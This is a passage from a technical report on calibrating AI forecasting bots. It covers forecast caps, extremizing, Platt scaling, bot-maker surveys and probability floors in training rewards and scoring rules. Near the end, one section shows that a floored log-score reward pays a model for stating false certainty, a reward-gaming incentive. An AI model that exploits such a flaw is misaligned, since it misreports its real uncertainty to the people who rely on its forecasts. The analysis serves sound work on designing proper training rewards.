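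The prize formula barely changes this incentive. Each winner's share of the pool is proportional to the square of its total score. The bot that finished seventh in the spring had about 4,000 points, so losing another 230 would have dropped it two places and reduced its prize by about 11%. For that bot, squaring changes the break-even failure rate only from one in 255 to about one in 248.

In its mid-year newsletter, *FutureEval* (2026), Metaculus told bot makers that capping their forecasts was worthwhile. It explained this at more length in a review of eleven of its own analyses (Metaculus, 2026), writing that one very confident mistake "can erase a season of gains". That is an exaggeration for the best bots, because even the worst possible score, −691, would have removed only about a sixth of the seventh-placed bot's total. But it would have wiped out the season's gains of a bot that averaged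 two points per question.

### Two surveys of bot makers

Metaculus's *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* reports that 39 bot makers, 29 of them prize winners, described their methods after the fall 2025 tournament. Metaculus's later review found that 38% of the winners capped their forecasts, with 47% of the top 15 and 29% of the lower half doing so. It also found that capping had a correlation of +0.48 with score across all the winners (p = 0.005), the strongest of any method in that group.

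The percentages correspond to 7 capped bots out of 15 in the upper half and 4 out of 14 in the lower half. If capping had no connection with rank, a gap at least this large in favour of the upper half would arise about 27% of the time. The correlation is stronger evidence than the split because it also accounts for how far apart the scores were, but it may therefore depend on a few capped bots that did extremely well or a few uncapped ones that did badly.

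In the spring 2026 survey, by contrast, capping had almost no correlation with the average peer score (−0.03, p = 0.85, with 41 bots). Metaculus's *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* covers 48 bot makers in that survey and calculates correlations only for bots that had answered at least 100 questions.

For extremizing it was −0.30 (p = 0.055), so bots that pushed their forecasts toward 0 or 1 tended to score worse. But Metaculus tested 33 features, and even if none of them affected scores, one or two would be expected to fall below p = 0.05 by chance. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value for extremizing rises to 0.365, and none of the 33 features is significant.

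Bot makers' accounts of extremizing are mostly negative. One maker dropped it halfway through the season because it seemed to distort the original forecasts. Another tried it and then stopped using it. A third maker's bot finished 20th in the fall, then fell to about 63rd in the spring after the maker added extremizing and several other features. Extremizing may not have caused the drop, because the maker also added a rule that stopped the bot from forecasting when it found too little research, which probably made it miss questions.

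The maker who gave up halfway also described "extremizing" numeric forecasts by increasing their standard deviation. This makes a forecast less certain, which is the opposite of extremizing. If other makers used the word the same way when they answered the survey, the correlation of −0.30 combines two opposite corrections.

### Why the correlation disappeared

Chance could account for most of the change. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about +0.14 to +0.72 in the fall (29 bots) and from about −0.33 to +0.28 in the spring (41 bots), so a true correlation of +0.2 would fit both. Capping was also the strongest of many candidate features in the fall, and the strongest result in a small survey is usually an overestimate. If Metaculus tested 33 features then too, there was roughly a 15% chance that at least one would reach p = 0.005 even if none had any effect.

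Other features changed just as much between the surveys.

| Feature | Fall 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Caps forecasts | +0.48 (winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculates base rates explicitly | +0.38 (winners only) | +0.02 |
| Tests the bot against the human community's forecasts | −0.32 (winners only) | +0.17 |
| Number of research sources | +0.42 | +0.19 |
| Hours of development | +0.08 | +0.32 |

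All three correlations among winners disappeared or changed sign. This is consistent with chance, but it could also be because the spring correlations include bots that won nothing. Prize-winning bots tend to have good models and good research, so their ranking may depend on a few bad misses, which would make a cap matter more. In a wider group, differences between models could hide the effect. The strongest correlation in the spring was +0.42, for using GPT-5.4 to make the final forecast. Repeating the calculation for the 30 spring winners alone would test this explanation.

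Self-selection is a less convincing explanation because it affected both surveys. Winners had to reply to receive their prizes. They made up 62% of the spring sample, although only 28% of all participating owners won a prize. In the fall sample, they made up 74%. Bots that ruined their season with one uncapped error are probably missing from both samples. Their absence should make caps look less useful than they are, especially when only winners are compared, so self-selection can't easily explain why the correlation was higher in the fall.

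Better models might also have reduced the need for a cap. The bot team trailed the professional forecasters by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in the spring of 2026. The gap was 0.26 points in Wilson's results for the summer tournament. In earlier tournaments, the bot team's scores against the professionals were noticeably skewed toward large losses, but in the spring of 2026 Metaculus found only a very slight skew. This change is the best evidence that gross errors have become rarer.

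This explanation of the surveys has two weaknesses. Metaculus has no comparison with professionals for the fall of 2025, so the improvement may have come before the first survey. The team's median also hides most blunders by individual bots, so those blunders may still be common.

A more basic problem with both surveys is that a useful cap would barely affect their results. Suppose a bot gives 99.9% on 60 questions a season and one in a hundred of those forecasts fails. A 99% cap is then clearly right and raises the bot's score by about 84 points a season on average, or 0.28 points per question. But the averages of the spring's top ten bots alone ranged from 13.2 to 18.9 points per question. With differences that large, the cap would produce a correlation of less than 0.1, and with 41 bots a correlation has to reach about 0.31 to be statistically significant.

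In 55% of seasons, none of the 60 forecasts would fail, and the capped bot would finish 54 points behind an otherwise identical bot without a cap. So even a cap that improves scores in the long run would look like a mistake in most seasons.

By the same arithmetic, the fall result seems too large for capping alone to explain. A correlation of +0.48 means that the capped winners were about one standard deviation ahead of the others. Among the spring's top ten, a standard deviation was about 630 points. If the fall scores were spread at least as widely, a 99% cap would explain the lead only if it had lowered about three wrong forecasts of 99.9% for each capped bot. A 95% cap would have had to lower nearly two. Capping was probably partly a sign of a careful maker. The top 15 in the fall also spent about $1.40 per question, compared with $0.50 in the lower half, and 40% of them calculated base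 rates rigorously, compared with 7%.

The surveys recorded only whether a bot had a cap, so a bot limited to 99.5% and one limited to 90% both count as capped. A maker who used the template without checking its limits might have answered no even though their bot was capped. Such mistakes make any real correlation look weaker.

### The errors that caps insure against

In the spring survey, 37 bot makers shared lessons from their experience for others to use, and Metaculus published the replies in full. Few of them had run controlled comparisons, so their opinions about what works are weak evidence, but their descriptions of particular mistakes are more useful.

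A bot can lose many points by mistaking an open question for a settled one. One question in an earlier tournament asked whether Discord would announce plans for an IPO before July 1, 2025. Suppose a bot mistook an old article about Discord's plans for the announcement and gave yes a 99.9% probability. The answer was no. If the other bots had given no a 90% probability on average, this bot would have lost about 680 points. A 99% cap would have reduced the loss to 450 points, and a 95% cap to 289, which is still more than a good bot earns in ten questions.

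The better remedy is to tell the model that the event has not happened yet. Metaculus does this in the prompt for its own bots and recommends an explicit check to other bot makers. A spring entrant who left it out lost 90 points. Another entrant traced their bot's worst result, almost twice as bad as its next worst, to the lack of a similar instruction.

A 99% cap would probably not have helped the entrant who lost 90 points. On a yes-or-no question, that loss means the bot's probability for the actual outcome was about 41% of its rivals' average. If the bot had given the outcome 1%, its rivals would have averaged only about 2.5%, so most of them would have been badly wrong too. More likely, the bot gave it something like 20% when the others gave it 50%, and an ordinary cap would not change a 20% forecast.

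Running several forecasters doesn't always prevent a bot from misreading a question. The entrant who lost 90 points also had a bot whose nearly independent forecasters all made the same "very silly assumption" about a question's resolution criteria. Taking the median of their forecasts can't remove an error they all share, but a cap still limits how many points the bot loses because of it.

Stale information causes similar trouble. One bot maker said many of the bot's mistakes came from missing the latest value of a quantity or underestimating how much it could vary. Another switched to Claude Opus 4.6 mid-season, found it overconfident and blamed it for a poor result. The survey gives little support for this, since bots that used Opus 4.6 for the final forecast did slightly better than average (+0.16, far from statistically significant).

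Unit mistakes are mainly a problem on numeric questions, where a cap on yes-or-no forecasts has no effect. The maker of nostreambot, the best open-source bot in the fall of 2025, lost 80 points on one question because of a unit bug. The uniform layer under every numeric forecast limits such losses, but checking the units before submitting is better protection.

Much of what went wrong was unrelated to overconfidence. Nostreambot lost about 150 points by missing ten questions, nearly twice as many as were lost to the unit mistake. Another bot used up its daily budget after about four questions and then answered 50% to every question after that. A cap would not have prevented either failure.

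One maker's bot instead estimated how often events of the same type happen, then let the LLM move the forecast only a certain distance from that base rate. If the base rate is 3% and the LLM misreads an old article as proof, a fixed 99% cap still lets the forecast go to 99%, while a limit on the distance from the base rate could stop it at, say, 20%. The same limit will also keep the forecast too low when there is good evidence that the event is about to happen. The maker considered the base rates the most important part of the bot, but gave no comparison of results with and without the limit.

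One entrant in the spring tournament said that "many bots would benefit" from fixed caps. The entrant who had allowed forecasts of 0.1% and 99.9% thought this had made little difference, but had not yet checked.

### Rescoring old forecasts

Researchers could test caps properly without running a new tournament. Because a cap is applied after the bot makes its forecast, they could take the original forecasts from a past season, apply caps of 99%, 97%, 95% and 90%, and recalculate the scores. Only the cap would change, which removes the main weakness of the surveys. The bots also made these forecasts before anyone knew the answers, so their searches could not have turned up the outcomes, a common problem when bots are tested on old questions.

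The researchers would need the probabilities from before any existing cap, so they would have to use the bots' logs as well as the submitted forecasts. They should also choose the best cap using one season's data and test it on the next season, because the best cap in a single season may depend on whether one surprising event happened.

Metaculus's own bots would be good for testing a cap. Metaculus ran 65 of them in spring 2026, with the same prompt and different models, and left them unchanged all season. They could supply up to about 10,800 forecasts, but only on about 166 yes-or-no questions. If one misleading article fooled 40 bots, that would be closer to one failure than to 40, so the margin of error should depend on the number of questions rather than forecasts. It would also help to separate misread questions from real surprises, since a better prompt may prevent the misreadings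 and make the cap less useful.

Nobody appears to have published a test that rescores old bot forecasts to find the best limit. The closest is a comparison by Aitchison and colleagues, who used 113 yes-or-no questions from the second quarter of 2025 and found that removing or widening their 5% limit made little difference. However, they were studying how to combine models, and they applied the limit to an average of several models' forecasts, which is usually less extreme than the individual forecasts. Such a test is practical, since Metaculus has already rescored old bot forecasts to test Platt scaling, and it offers to share its data with researchers.

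A maker could also run the test on a single bot. One spring entrant called automatic tracking of Brier and log scores the most useful development tool, and such a log contains all the data needed for rescoring. But one bot would take about four years to collect 700 extreme forecasts, at 60 a season and three seasons a year.

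## Extremizing: moving AI forecasts toward 0 and 1

A floor can help only if the lowest forecasts are too low, but some builders of AI forecasters think theirs are too high. They find that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%, such as 5% for events that almost never happen and 60% for events that are fairly sure. They correct this by extremizing, which means multiplying the log-odds by a factor above 1 to move forecasts away from 50%. A floor raises the lowest of those forecasts again, so a system that uses both needs a good reason for each.

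### Why averages are too moderate

One argument for extremizing predates language models and applies to any average of forecasts. Suppose two analysts both start at 50% on whether a bill will pass. One then talks to the committee chair, and the other sees a count of votes. Each piece of evidence is four times as likely if the bill will pass as if it will fail, so each analyst forecasts 80%, and the average is also 80%. Someone with both pieces of evidence would multiply the odds by four twice, from 1:1 to 16:1, and forecast 94%. The average is too moderate because neither forecast reflects what the other analyst knows.

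Baron, Mellers and colleagues made this argument in *Two reasons to make aggregated probability forecasts more extreme* (2014), and Satopää, Baron and colleagues proposed a correction on the log-odds scale in the same year. On that scale the analysts' average is 1.39 and the right answer is 2.77, so the slope should be 2. If both analysts had seen the same vote count and nothing else, 80% would already be right and a slope of 2 would make the forecast overconfident. The slope should be higher when the forecasters' information overlaps less.

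The paper's other reason for extremizing is that random errors near the ends of the scale don't cancel when forecasts are averaged. Forecasts of 0.5%, 2% and 7.6% are evenly spaced in log-odds, but their average is 3.4% rather than 2%. Taking the median, or averaging the log-odds, avoids this problem.

Several runs of one language model may provide little separate information to pool. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) found that even combining three different models made forecasts worse on ForecastBench. Two of the models were weaker than the third, and their forecasts were highly correlated because all three used the same prompts and search tools.

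The example of the bill also depends on starting from 50%. Suppose that only 10% of such bills pass, and that each piece of evidence is three times as likely if this bill will pass as if it won't. Each analyst now forecasts 25%, and someone with both pieces of evidence would forecast 50%. A slope of 2 moves the average of 25% further from that answer, to 10%, because it pushes the forecast away from 50% instead of away from the base rate of 10%. Platt scaling can make the right adjustment if its constant is set correctly, here to about 2.2, but a slope alone cannot.

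### The AIA Forecaster

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that extremizes as its last step. Ten agents, each running OpenAI's o3 model, research a question separately. Each one chooses its own searches, reads the results and searches again before it gives a probability. Another LLM, the supervisor, then compares their reasoning, identifies disagreements (over the base rate, for instance) and runs more searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor reports high confidence in it, and otherwise uses the average of the ten. Finally, the system multiplies the forecast's log-odds by √3, or about 1.73.

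Alur and colleagues call the last step Platt scaling, although they do not fit the slope to past outcomes. They took √3 from work by Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) on combining experts, so as not to tailor the slope to their own benchmark. They also prove that this step is equivalent to an extremizing formula from Baron and colleagues, which turns a forecast p into

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

Dividing the top and bottom by pᵃ gives 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵃ). The odds of the new forecast are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵃ, and their logarithm is a × ln(p/(1 − p)), which is Platt scaling with slope a and no constant. When there are several forecasts, the extremizing formula averages their log-odds before multiplying by a. The AIA Forecaster instead averages the probabilities and applies the slope afterwards, so the supervisor can revise the average first.

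The main test used 498 questions from ForecastBench that had already resolved, with searches restricted to earlier news.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Supervisor's version, no slope | 0.1125 |
| Average log-odds, slope √3 | 0.1085 |
| Average probability, slope √3 | 0.1076 |
| Superforecasters' median | 0.1110 |

The slope improved the plain average's score by 0.0064, more than averaging ten runs had gained over using one. The full system, with both the supervisor and the slope, also scored 0.1076, so the slope improved the supervisor's version by 0.0049. The system would have trailed the superforecasters without the slope, but finished slightly ahead of them with it, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

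### Hedging or pooling

Alur and colleagues attribute the gain from extremizing to its correction of hedging. They suspect that training on human ratings makes models cautious, so a model gives 60% where 85% would be right, or 95% when the outcome is certain. Changing the prompt did little to reduce the hedging.

Their two examples of hedging are not very convincing. In one, o3 gave a 97% chance that a swimming world record would survive the next month. The record had stood for 14 years, so o3 calculated a weekly risk of about 0.13%, or roughly 0.6% for the month. It then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. But the month included the Paris Olympics, and o3's reasoning included the fact that swimmers tend to break records at major meets, so a 3% risk was not obviously too high. A slope of √3 reduces that risk to 0.24%, less than half the risk in an ordinary month.

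In the other example, o3 estimated the historical rate at about 61% and gave a 60% chance that a corporate bond index would rise over a month. The index did rise, but that doesn't make 60% a bad forecast. Applying the slope would raise the forecast to 67% without any new reason to expect a rise.

The improvement over 498 questions is much better evidence that the forecasts were too moderate, but it does not show why. Alur and colleagues also tried a range of slopes on the superforecasters' median, which was based on about eight people per question, and the best was 1.72, almost exactly √3. Superforecasters have not gone through a chatbot's training, so pooling probably accounts for much of the effect. The best slope for the AIA Forecaster was higher, at 2.27, so hedging by the models may also contribute.

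### A floor after the slope

The table shows what happens to low forecasts when a system applies the slope and then a 1% floor. The last two columns give break-even frequencies. The slope improves the average score only if the events happen less often than the break-even frequency.

| Original forecast | After slope √3 | After slope and 1% floor | Break-even, log score | Break-even, Brier score |
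|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18.7% | 18.7% | 24.1% | 24.4% |
| 10% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| 5% | 0.61% | 1% | 2.1% | 2.8% |
| 2% | 0.12% | 1% | 0.67% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 0.035% | 1% | 0.29% | 0.52% |

The floor affects every original forecast below 6.6%. It undoes about a quarter of the slope's effect in log-odds for an original forecast of 5%, about three quarters for 2%, and all of it for 1%. An original forecast of 0.5% ends up higher than it started. If the models' log-odds are too close to zero by the same factor over the whole range, the floor cancels the correction where it is largest.

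That is a big assumption, because the evidence for the slope comes mainly from the middle of the range. The largest improvements in the AIA Forecaster's Brier score came from original forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. When an event does not happen, moving its forecast from 30% to 18.7% improves the Brier score by 0.055, while moving it from 5% to 0.61% improves it by only 0.0025. A slope could therefore do well on the benchmark while making the lowest forecasts much too low.

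Forecasts near zero also have to be more hedged for the slope to improve them. At 30%, the slope improves the log score if the events happen less than 24% of the time, so the original forecast has to be only about a quarter too high. At 2%, the events have to happen less than 0.67% of the time, so the original forecast has to be about three times the actual rate. Claude's low forecasts on KalshiBench were already much too low, so the slope would have made their log score worse.

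A floor can limit the harm from using the wrong slope. For example, a slope might reduce a 2% forecast to 0.12%. Raising the result to a 1% floor worsens the expected log score by about 0.006 log units per forecast if 0.12% is right, and improves it by about 0.034 if 2% is right. If these are the only two possibilities, the floor improves the expected score overall unless the slope has more than about an 84% chance of being right.

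### Clipping before the slope

Some systems clip forecasts before extremizing them. Murphy's forecasting agent limits each run to between 2% and 98%, averages the runs, and then applies Platt scaling, so the final forecast can fall outside that range. With a slope of √3, for example, an average of 2% would become 0.12%.

For a single forecast, clipping can come before or after extremizing, as long as the limit is converted. Clipping at 6.6% and then multiplying the log odds by √3 gives the same result as multiplying first and then clipping at 1%. Clipping at 1% before multiplying allows final forecasts as low as 0.035%.

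The order matters more when the system combines several runs. Suppose nine runs give 20% and one, having misread the question, gives 0.01%. Averaging the log-odds gives 10.3%, or 16.3% if the system first clips the stray run to 2%. If the system averages the probabilities instead, the same clip only changes the result from 18.0% to 18.2%. An early clip protects against one bad run, mostly in systems that average log-odds, while a late clip limits the final forecast the user receives. A system can use both, with different limits.

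A failed run causes the opposite problem. In Murphy's system, a run that crashes counts as 50%. If four runs give 95% and the fifth crashes, averaging the probabilities gives only 86%, and averaging the log-odds gives about 91%. A fitted slope would partly compensate for such crashes, but leaving out the failed run is simpler and does not distort the other forecasts.

### The same slope on a newer model

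Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), a team that included some of the same researchers, later tested the slope again in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. They used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with web search to forecast 1,587 ForecastBench questions released between May and July 2026. A slope of √3 worsened the Brier score from 0.1517 to 0.1542.

The slope also made related forecasts less consistent. The probabilities for a question and its negation should add up to 100%, and the average squared gap from that total rose by 61%.

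The result is a reason not to reuse √3, but it does not directly test the AIA Forecaster's method. The original score of 0.1517 came from a single run of GPT-5.1, whereas the earlier test applied the slope to an average of ten runs. A single run has no separate forecasts to pool, so the argument from the two analysts doesn't apply. Averaging ten runs without a slope improved the score to 0.1417. Yuan and colleagues do not report a score for that average with the slope applied, which would be the closer comparison.

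Random variation between runs is another reason to expect a different slope. A run often gives 2% because it happened to come out low, and the event is likelier than that. Extremizing makes such errors worse, while averaging removes many of them. Single runs also varied more in the later study. The average Brier score of single runs exceeds the Brier score of their average forecast by the mean squared distance of the runs from that average. The published scores therefore imply that a GPT-5.1 run typically differed from the ten-run average by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 6.5 for the AIA Forecaster's runs.

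GPT-5.1 may also hedge less than o3 did. Its prompt said that scoring would penalize overconfidence, which should have encouraged hedging and given the slope more to correct, but the slope still made the forecasts worse. The new questions may also have contributed to the change, and some of it could be chance, since Yuan and colleagues did not test whether the slope's effect differed significantly from zero.

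Mild shrinkage did slightly better than no correction. Moving each forecast toward the average for a group of related questions improved the score to 0.1503, and reducing all the probabilities by the same percentage improved it to 0.1498. Reducing every probability makes low forecasts more extreme and high ones less extreme. The small improvement from this suggests that GPT-5.1's probabilities for yes were too high, a bias that a slope cannot fix.

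A much larger improvement, to 0.1375, came from a small model trained to reconsider the forecasts for a group of related questions together with the reasoning behind them. Without the reasoning, the same approach reached only 0.1476. A slope adjusts a 5% forecast the same way whether it came from good evidence or a cautious guess.

### Different corrections for different questions

One slope for all questions can also hide opposite errors. In Murphy's tests, forecasts tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics that supplies the benchmark's temperature questions. The correction therefore had a separate adjustment for each source s:

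corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b + δₛ

The slope a and constant b are the same for every question. Murphy fitted them and the adjustments δₛ to all the questions except the one being corrected. Murphy also penalized large adjustments so that a source with few questions would not get an extreme one.

The source matters because base rates on ForecastBench vary widely. According to Murphy, swimming world records survive in about 99% of questions about them, while share prices rise in about 58%. Moving a 97% forecast closer to 100% is often right for a record, but moving a share price forecast from 60% to 67% adds unjustified confidence. None of the methods Murphy compared did better than chance on share price questions.

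The adjustment δₛ is a shift, though, not a separate slope. If a source's forecasts lie on both sides of 50%, a positive shift makes the high ones more extreme and the low ones less extreme. It can correct overconfidence only if nearly all the source's forecasts are on the same side. A source with errors at both ends would need its own slope, and fitting that slope would take more resolved questions.

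In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, calibration raised the full system's score on a 0-to-100 index from 81.0 to 83.1 with one correction for all sources, and to 83.5 with a separate correction for each source. A single correction did not improve a simpler system without search, because it made extreme forecasts less extreme when they were already right. Correcting each source separately raised that system's score by 3.5 points.

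But that index was 100 × (1 − |p − y|), which is not a proper score. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects 58 points for reporting 70% and 70 points for reporting 100%. It therefore rewards extremizing even when the original forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Murphy later replaced it with an index based on the average Brier score, and the revised paper found no statistically clear gain from calibration for its main model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

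On 113 questions from Metaculus's bot tournament in the second quarter of 2025, Murphy's fitted correction improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.136 and also improved the log score, but slightly lowered the flawed index. Since that index favours extreme forecasts, the correction probably made the forecasts less extreme.

Metaculus applied Platt scaling to forecasts that bots had made in the first two quarters of 2025. The average Brier score improved by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions, and both gains were statistically significant. The gain on yes-or-no questions was two and a half times what √3 had added to the AIA Forecaster's average. Metaculus's summary doesn't give the fitted slope, so the improvement could have come from a slope above 1, which corrects hedged forecasts, or from one below 1, which corrects overconfident ones.

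Shrinkage is the more likely explanation. The bot team's scores in that period were skewed toward large losses, as overconfident forecasts would produce, and Murphy's correction for questions from one of the same tournaments also seems to have shrunk forecasts. The negative correlation for extremizing in the survey of bot makers is weak evidence for the same explanation. Metaculus's result is good evidence for recalibrating bots, but it doesn't support extremizing them unless the fitted slope turns out to be above 1.

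### A fitted slope or a fixed floor

A fitted correction can make forecasts more or less extreme, depending on the data. A floor is appropriate only when the lowest forecasts are too low, and a fixed slope of √3 only when forecasts are too moderate. But fitting requires resolved questions, preferably of the kind the system will face. Alur and colleagues found that a slope fitted to other questions from the same benchmark lowered the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1071, slightly better than √3. A slope fitted to a different benchmark lowered it to 0.1104, a little over half as much improvement.

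A more flexible correction could treat the tails separately. Alur and colleagues tried isotonic regression, which can fit any curve that never falls as the original forecast rises. It scored 0.1097 when fitted to the same benchmark and 0.1134 when fitted to the other, worse than Platt scaling both times. With a few hundred questions, the extra flexibility probably led it to fit chance patterns.

Data are scarcest at the extremes. To support a slope of √3 at 5%, a system would need about 140 independent forecasts of 5% with no event among them. With fewer, the upper limit on the event frequency would stay above the log-score break-even of 2.1%. At 2%, the system would need about 450 such forecasts. A benchmark of 498 questions will rarely contain that many at one level, so forecasts in the middle of the range determine much of the slope used in the tail.

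A fitted slope can go out of date when the model changes. Suppose a company fits a slope of √3 to a model that hedges, then switches to one that is perfectly calibrated. The old slope then adds an average of about 0.038 log units of loss per forecast at 2% and about 0.037 at 30%. A 1% floor removes about 90% of the added loss at 2% but none of it at 30%. The floor helps protect against an outdated slope in the tail, but the company still has to refit the slope to remove the remaining loss.

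Refitting is easier if the company keeps each original forecast along with the model's version, the number of runs and the kind of question. A slope that had suited o3 made GPT-5.1's forecasts worse, so a slope of 1 is a safer default than the old model's slope until enough questions have resolved for the new model.

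## Floors inside training rewards and scoring rules

Developers also put floors inside the scores they use to train or rank models. A floor there changes which forecasts earn the best score, and therefore what a model learns to forecast, but it does not alter a finished forecast.

Such training uses reinforcement learning. A model forecasts events that have already resolved, using only news from before the outcome, and software scores each forecast against what happened. Training then makes the model more likely to use the reasoning behind the better forecasts.

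### Why developers limit the log score

One very bad forecast can overwhelm the rest under the log score. *AlphaBet*, a training method that researchers at Georgia Tech and Amazon published in October 2026, has the model make 16 attempts at each question and compares each attempt's reward with the average. Suppose 15 attempts give 70% to what happened and one gives it 0%. The attempt that gave 0% scores minus infinity, so the average is also minus infinity and the comparison fails for all 16.

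If the last attempt instead gives a probability of one in a million, the comparison works but is lopsided. That attempt scores −13.8 and the others score −0.36, so the average is −1.2. The bad attempt is 12.6 below the average, while each good one is 0.84 above it. A floor of 0.001 would raise the worst score to −6.9 and roughly halve both distances.

Benchmarks have the same problem. Raghu and colleagues collected the confidence that an AI agent stated during 201 runs of customer-service tasks, mostly 90%, 95% or 100%. The agent's log score was 5.66 units worse than the score for always stating the overall success rate. The penalty for stating 95% on a failed task is only 3.0, so most of the loss must have come from statements of 100%. The software had clipped those to 99.9999%, which gives a penalty of 13.8 per failure. A limit of 99.9% would have halved that penalty, so the size of the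 reported gap depends heavily on a limit chosen for numerical reasons.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of resolved Polymarket questions, with dated news, for training and testing forecasting agents. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compares rewards. Both papers use a limit of 0.001 but apply it differently.

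| Source | Limit | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| *AlphaBet* | 0.001 | Probability of the outcome that happened |
| Ye and colleagues | 0.001 | Probability of the outcome that happened |
| Turtel and colleagues | 0.001 and 0.999 | The forecast, at both ends |
| Raghu and colleagues | 0.000001 and 0.999999 | The forecast, at both ends |

Ye and colleagues also apply their floor to the market's forecast when they compare it with a model's. If the model gave 0.01% to what happened and the market gave 0.09%, the two tie.

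### How a floor can reward false certainty

The first two rows of the table describe a flawed score, ln(max(p, e)), where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that happened. *AlphaBet* proves that a forecaster whose doubt is below e gets a better expected score by claiming certainty.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.05% chance that a bridge will close tomorrow, and e is 0.1%. Call this doubt d. If the bridge stays open, an honest forecast scores ln(1 − d) and a forecast of 0% scores 0, which is slightly better. If the bridge closes, both forecasts score ln(0.001), because both are below the floor. False certainty therefore has an advantage and no cost. Its expected gain is

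−(1 − d) ln(1 − d)

which is positive for every d between 0 and 1, and about 0.0005 in this example.

The proof covers doubts below the floor, but the incentive extends further. If d is above e, an honest forecaster scores ln d when the bridge closes, which beats the ln e that false certainty earns. False certainty now costs ln(d/e) in a share d of cases, and it still gains −ln(1 − d) in the rest. The two balance when

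d ln(d/e) = −(1 − d) ln(1 − d)

For small d the right-hand side is close to d, so ln(d/e) must be close to 1. The limit on d is therefore about 2.7 times the floor (2.718, the base of natural logarithms). With a floor of 0.1%, false certainty gets a better expected score than an honest forecast for any doubt up to about 0.27%. The limit is 2.7% with a floor of 1%, and 12.7% with a floor of 5%, where the approximation is starting to fail.

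On a yes-or-no question, the reward for this is tiny. It is largest when the doubt equals the floor, at about 0.001 log units for a floor of 0.1%.

Questions with many outcomes are more of a concern. In the earlier example of 200 candidates for a post, three favourites have 90% between them and each of the 197 outsiders has about 0.05%. A forecaster can cut every outsider to zero and divide their 10% among the favourites in proportion. The score is still ln(0.001) if an outsider wins, but it improves by ln(1/0.9), or 0.105, if a favourite wins. The expected gain is about 0.095, nearly a hundred times the maximum for a yes-or-no question.

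*AlphaBet* proves that the incentive exists but does not test whether a model learns to exploit it. Its main model is unaffected because it was trained with the Brier score as its reward, which needs no floor. Only some comparison runs used the floored log score, on questions with an average of 5.5 outcomes.

### Clipping the forecast at both ends

The flaw disappears if the software clips the whole forecast before scoring it, as Turtel and colleagues do. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, forecasts of 0%, 0.05% and 0.1% for the bridge all count as 0.1%, so a forecaster who claims certainty gets no extra credit when the bridge stays open.

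Honesty is still optimal under this rule. If the software scores the forecast as c, the expected score is

(1 − d) ln(1 − c) + d ln c

This is highest at c = d and falls as c moves away from d. When d is below the floor, the closest value the software allows is the floor. An honest forecast produces that value, but so does any other forecast below the floor, so the clipped score is proper but not strictly proper. When d is above the floor, the honest forecast is the only best one.

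The same approach works with several outcomes if the software raises each small probability to the floor and takes the difference proportionally from the other outcomes. In the 200-candidate example, the outsiders would rise to 0.1% each and the favourites' total would fall from 90% to about 80%, so cutting the outsiders to zero would gain nothing.

Clipping at 0.001, however, gives a model the same reward for forecasts of 0.1%, 0.001% and 0%, so training doesn't teach it to distinguish them. If it gives 0% to both a one-in-two-thousand risk and a one-in-a-million risk, no later correction can separate them. A limit of 0.000001 would preserve the distinction but double the penalty for each confident mistake. Developers whose users need probabilities below 0.1% have a reason to accept the larger penalty, but 0.001 is safer for other developers.

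### Five rewards on the same questions

Turtel and colleagues trained five copies of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events. The copies differed only in the reward used to train them. They tested the copies and the untrained model on 965 other questions, with five forecasts per question.

All five rewards are strictly proper before clipping, but they are sensitive to different parts of the range. Of the decision thresholds described earlier, Beta(2,8) gives the most weight to those around 12.5%, and Beta(8,8) to those around 50%. The spherical score is the probability given to the actual outcome divided by √(p² + (1 − p)²).

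| Reward used in training | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.5132 | 0.1653 | 0.0434 |
| Brier | −0.5185 | 0.1648 | 0.0568 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | 0.1680 | 0.0538 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | 0.1677 | 0.0449 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | 0.1731 | 0.0954 |
| No training | −0.5585 | 0.1861 | 0.1099 |

The log reward gave the best log score and calibration, and the Brier reward gave the best Brier score. But the two models' Brier scores differ by only 0.0005, and the main comparison used a single training run for each reward, so it is not good evidence that either reward is better overall.

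The Beta(8,8) reward puts less than 0.01% of its weight on thresholds below 10% or above 90%, so it hardly distinguishes a forecast of 10% from one of 0.1%. Training with it removed little of the original calibration error. This suggests that a reward needs some sensitivity near 0% and 100%, which is a reason to keep a floor on the log score low.

A low floor may matter less with the Brier reward, which already gives models little reason to study rare events. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with a test in which half the events have a 50% chance and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the others gets an average Brier score of about 0.125. One who knows nothing about the rare events but improves the score on the others from 0.25 to 0.15 gets about 0.10 and appears better.

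The calibration figures cannot show whether any of the models handled the extremes well, because Turtel and colleagues divided the forecasts into ten equal ranges, which puts everything from 0% to 10% in one group. They found that trained models made many more low forecasts than the untrained one. Since only 28.5% of the events happened, the untrained model had probably given too many of them a substantial chance, a problem that a floor would not have helped with.

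### Dividing rewards by their spread

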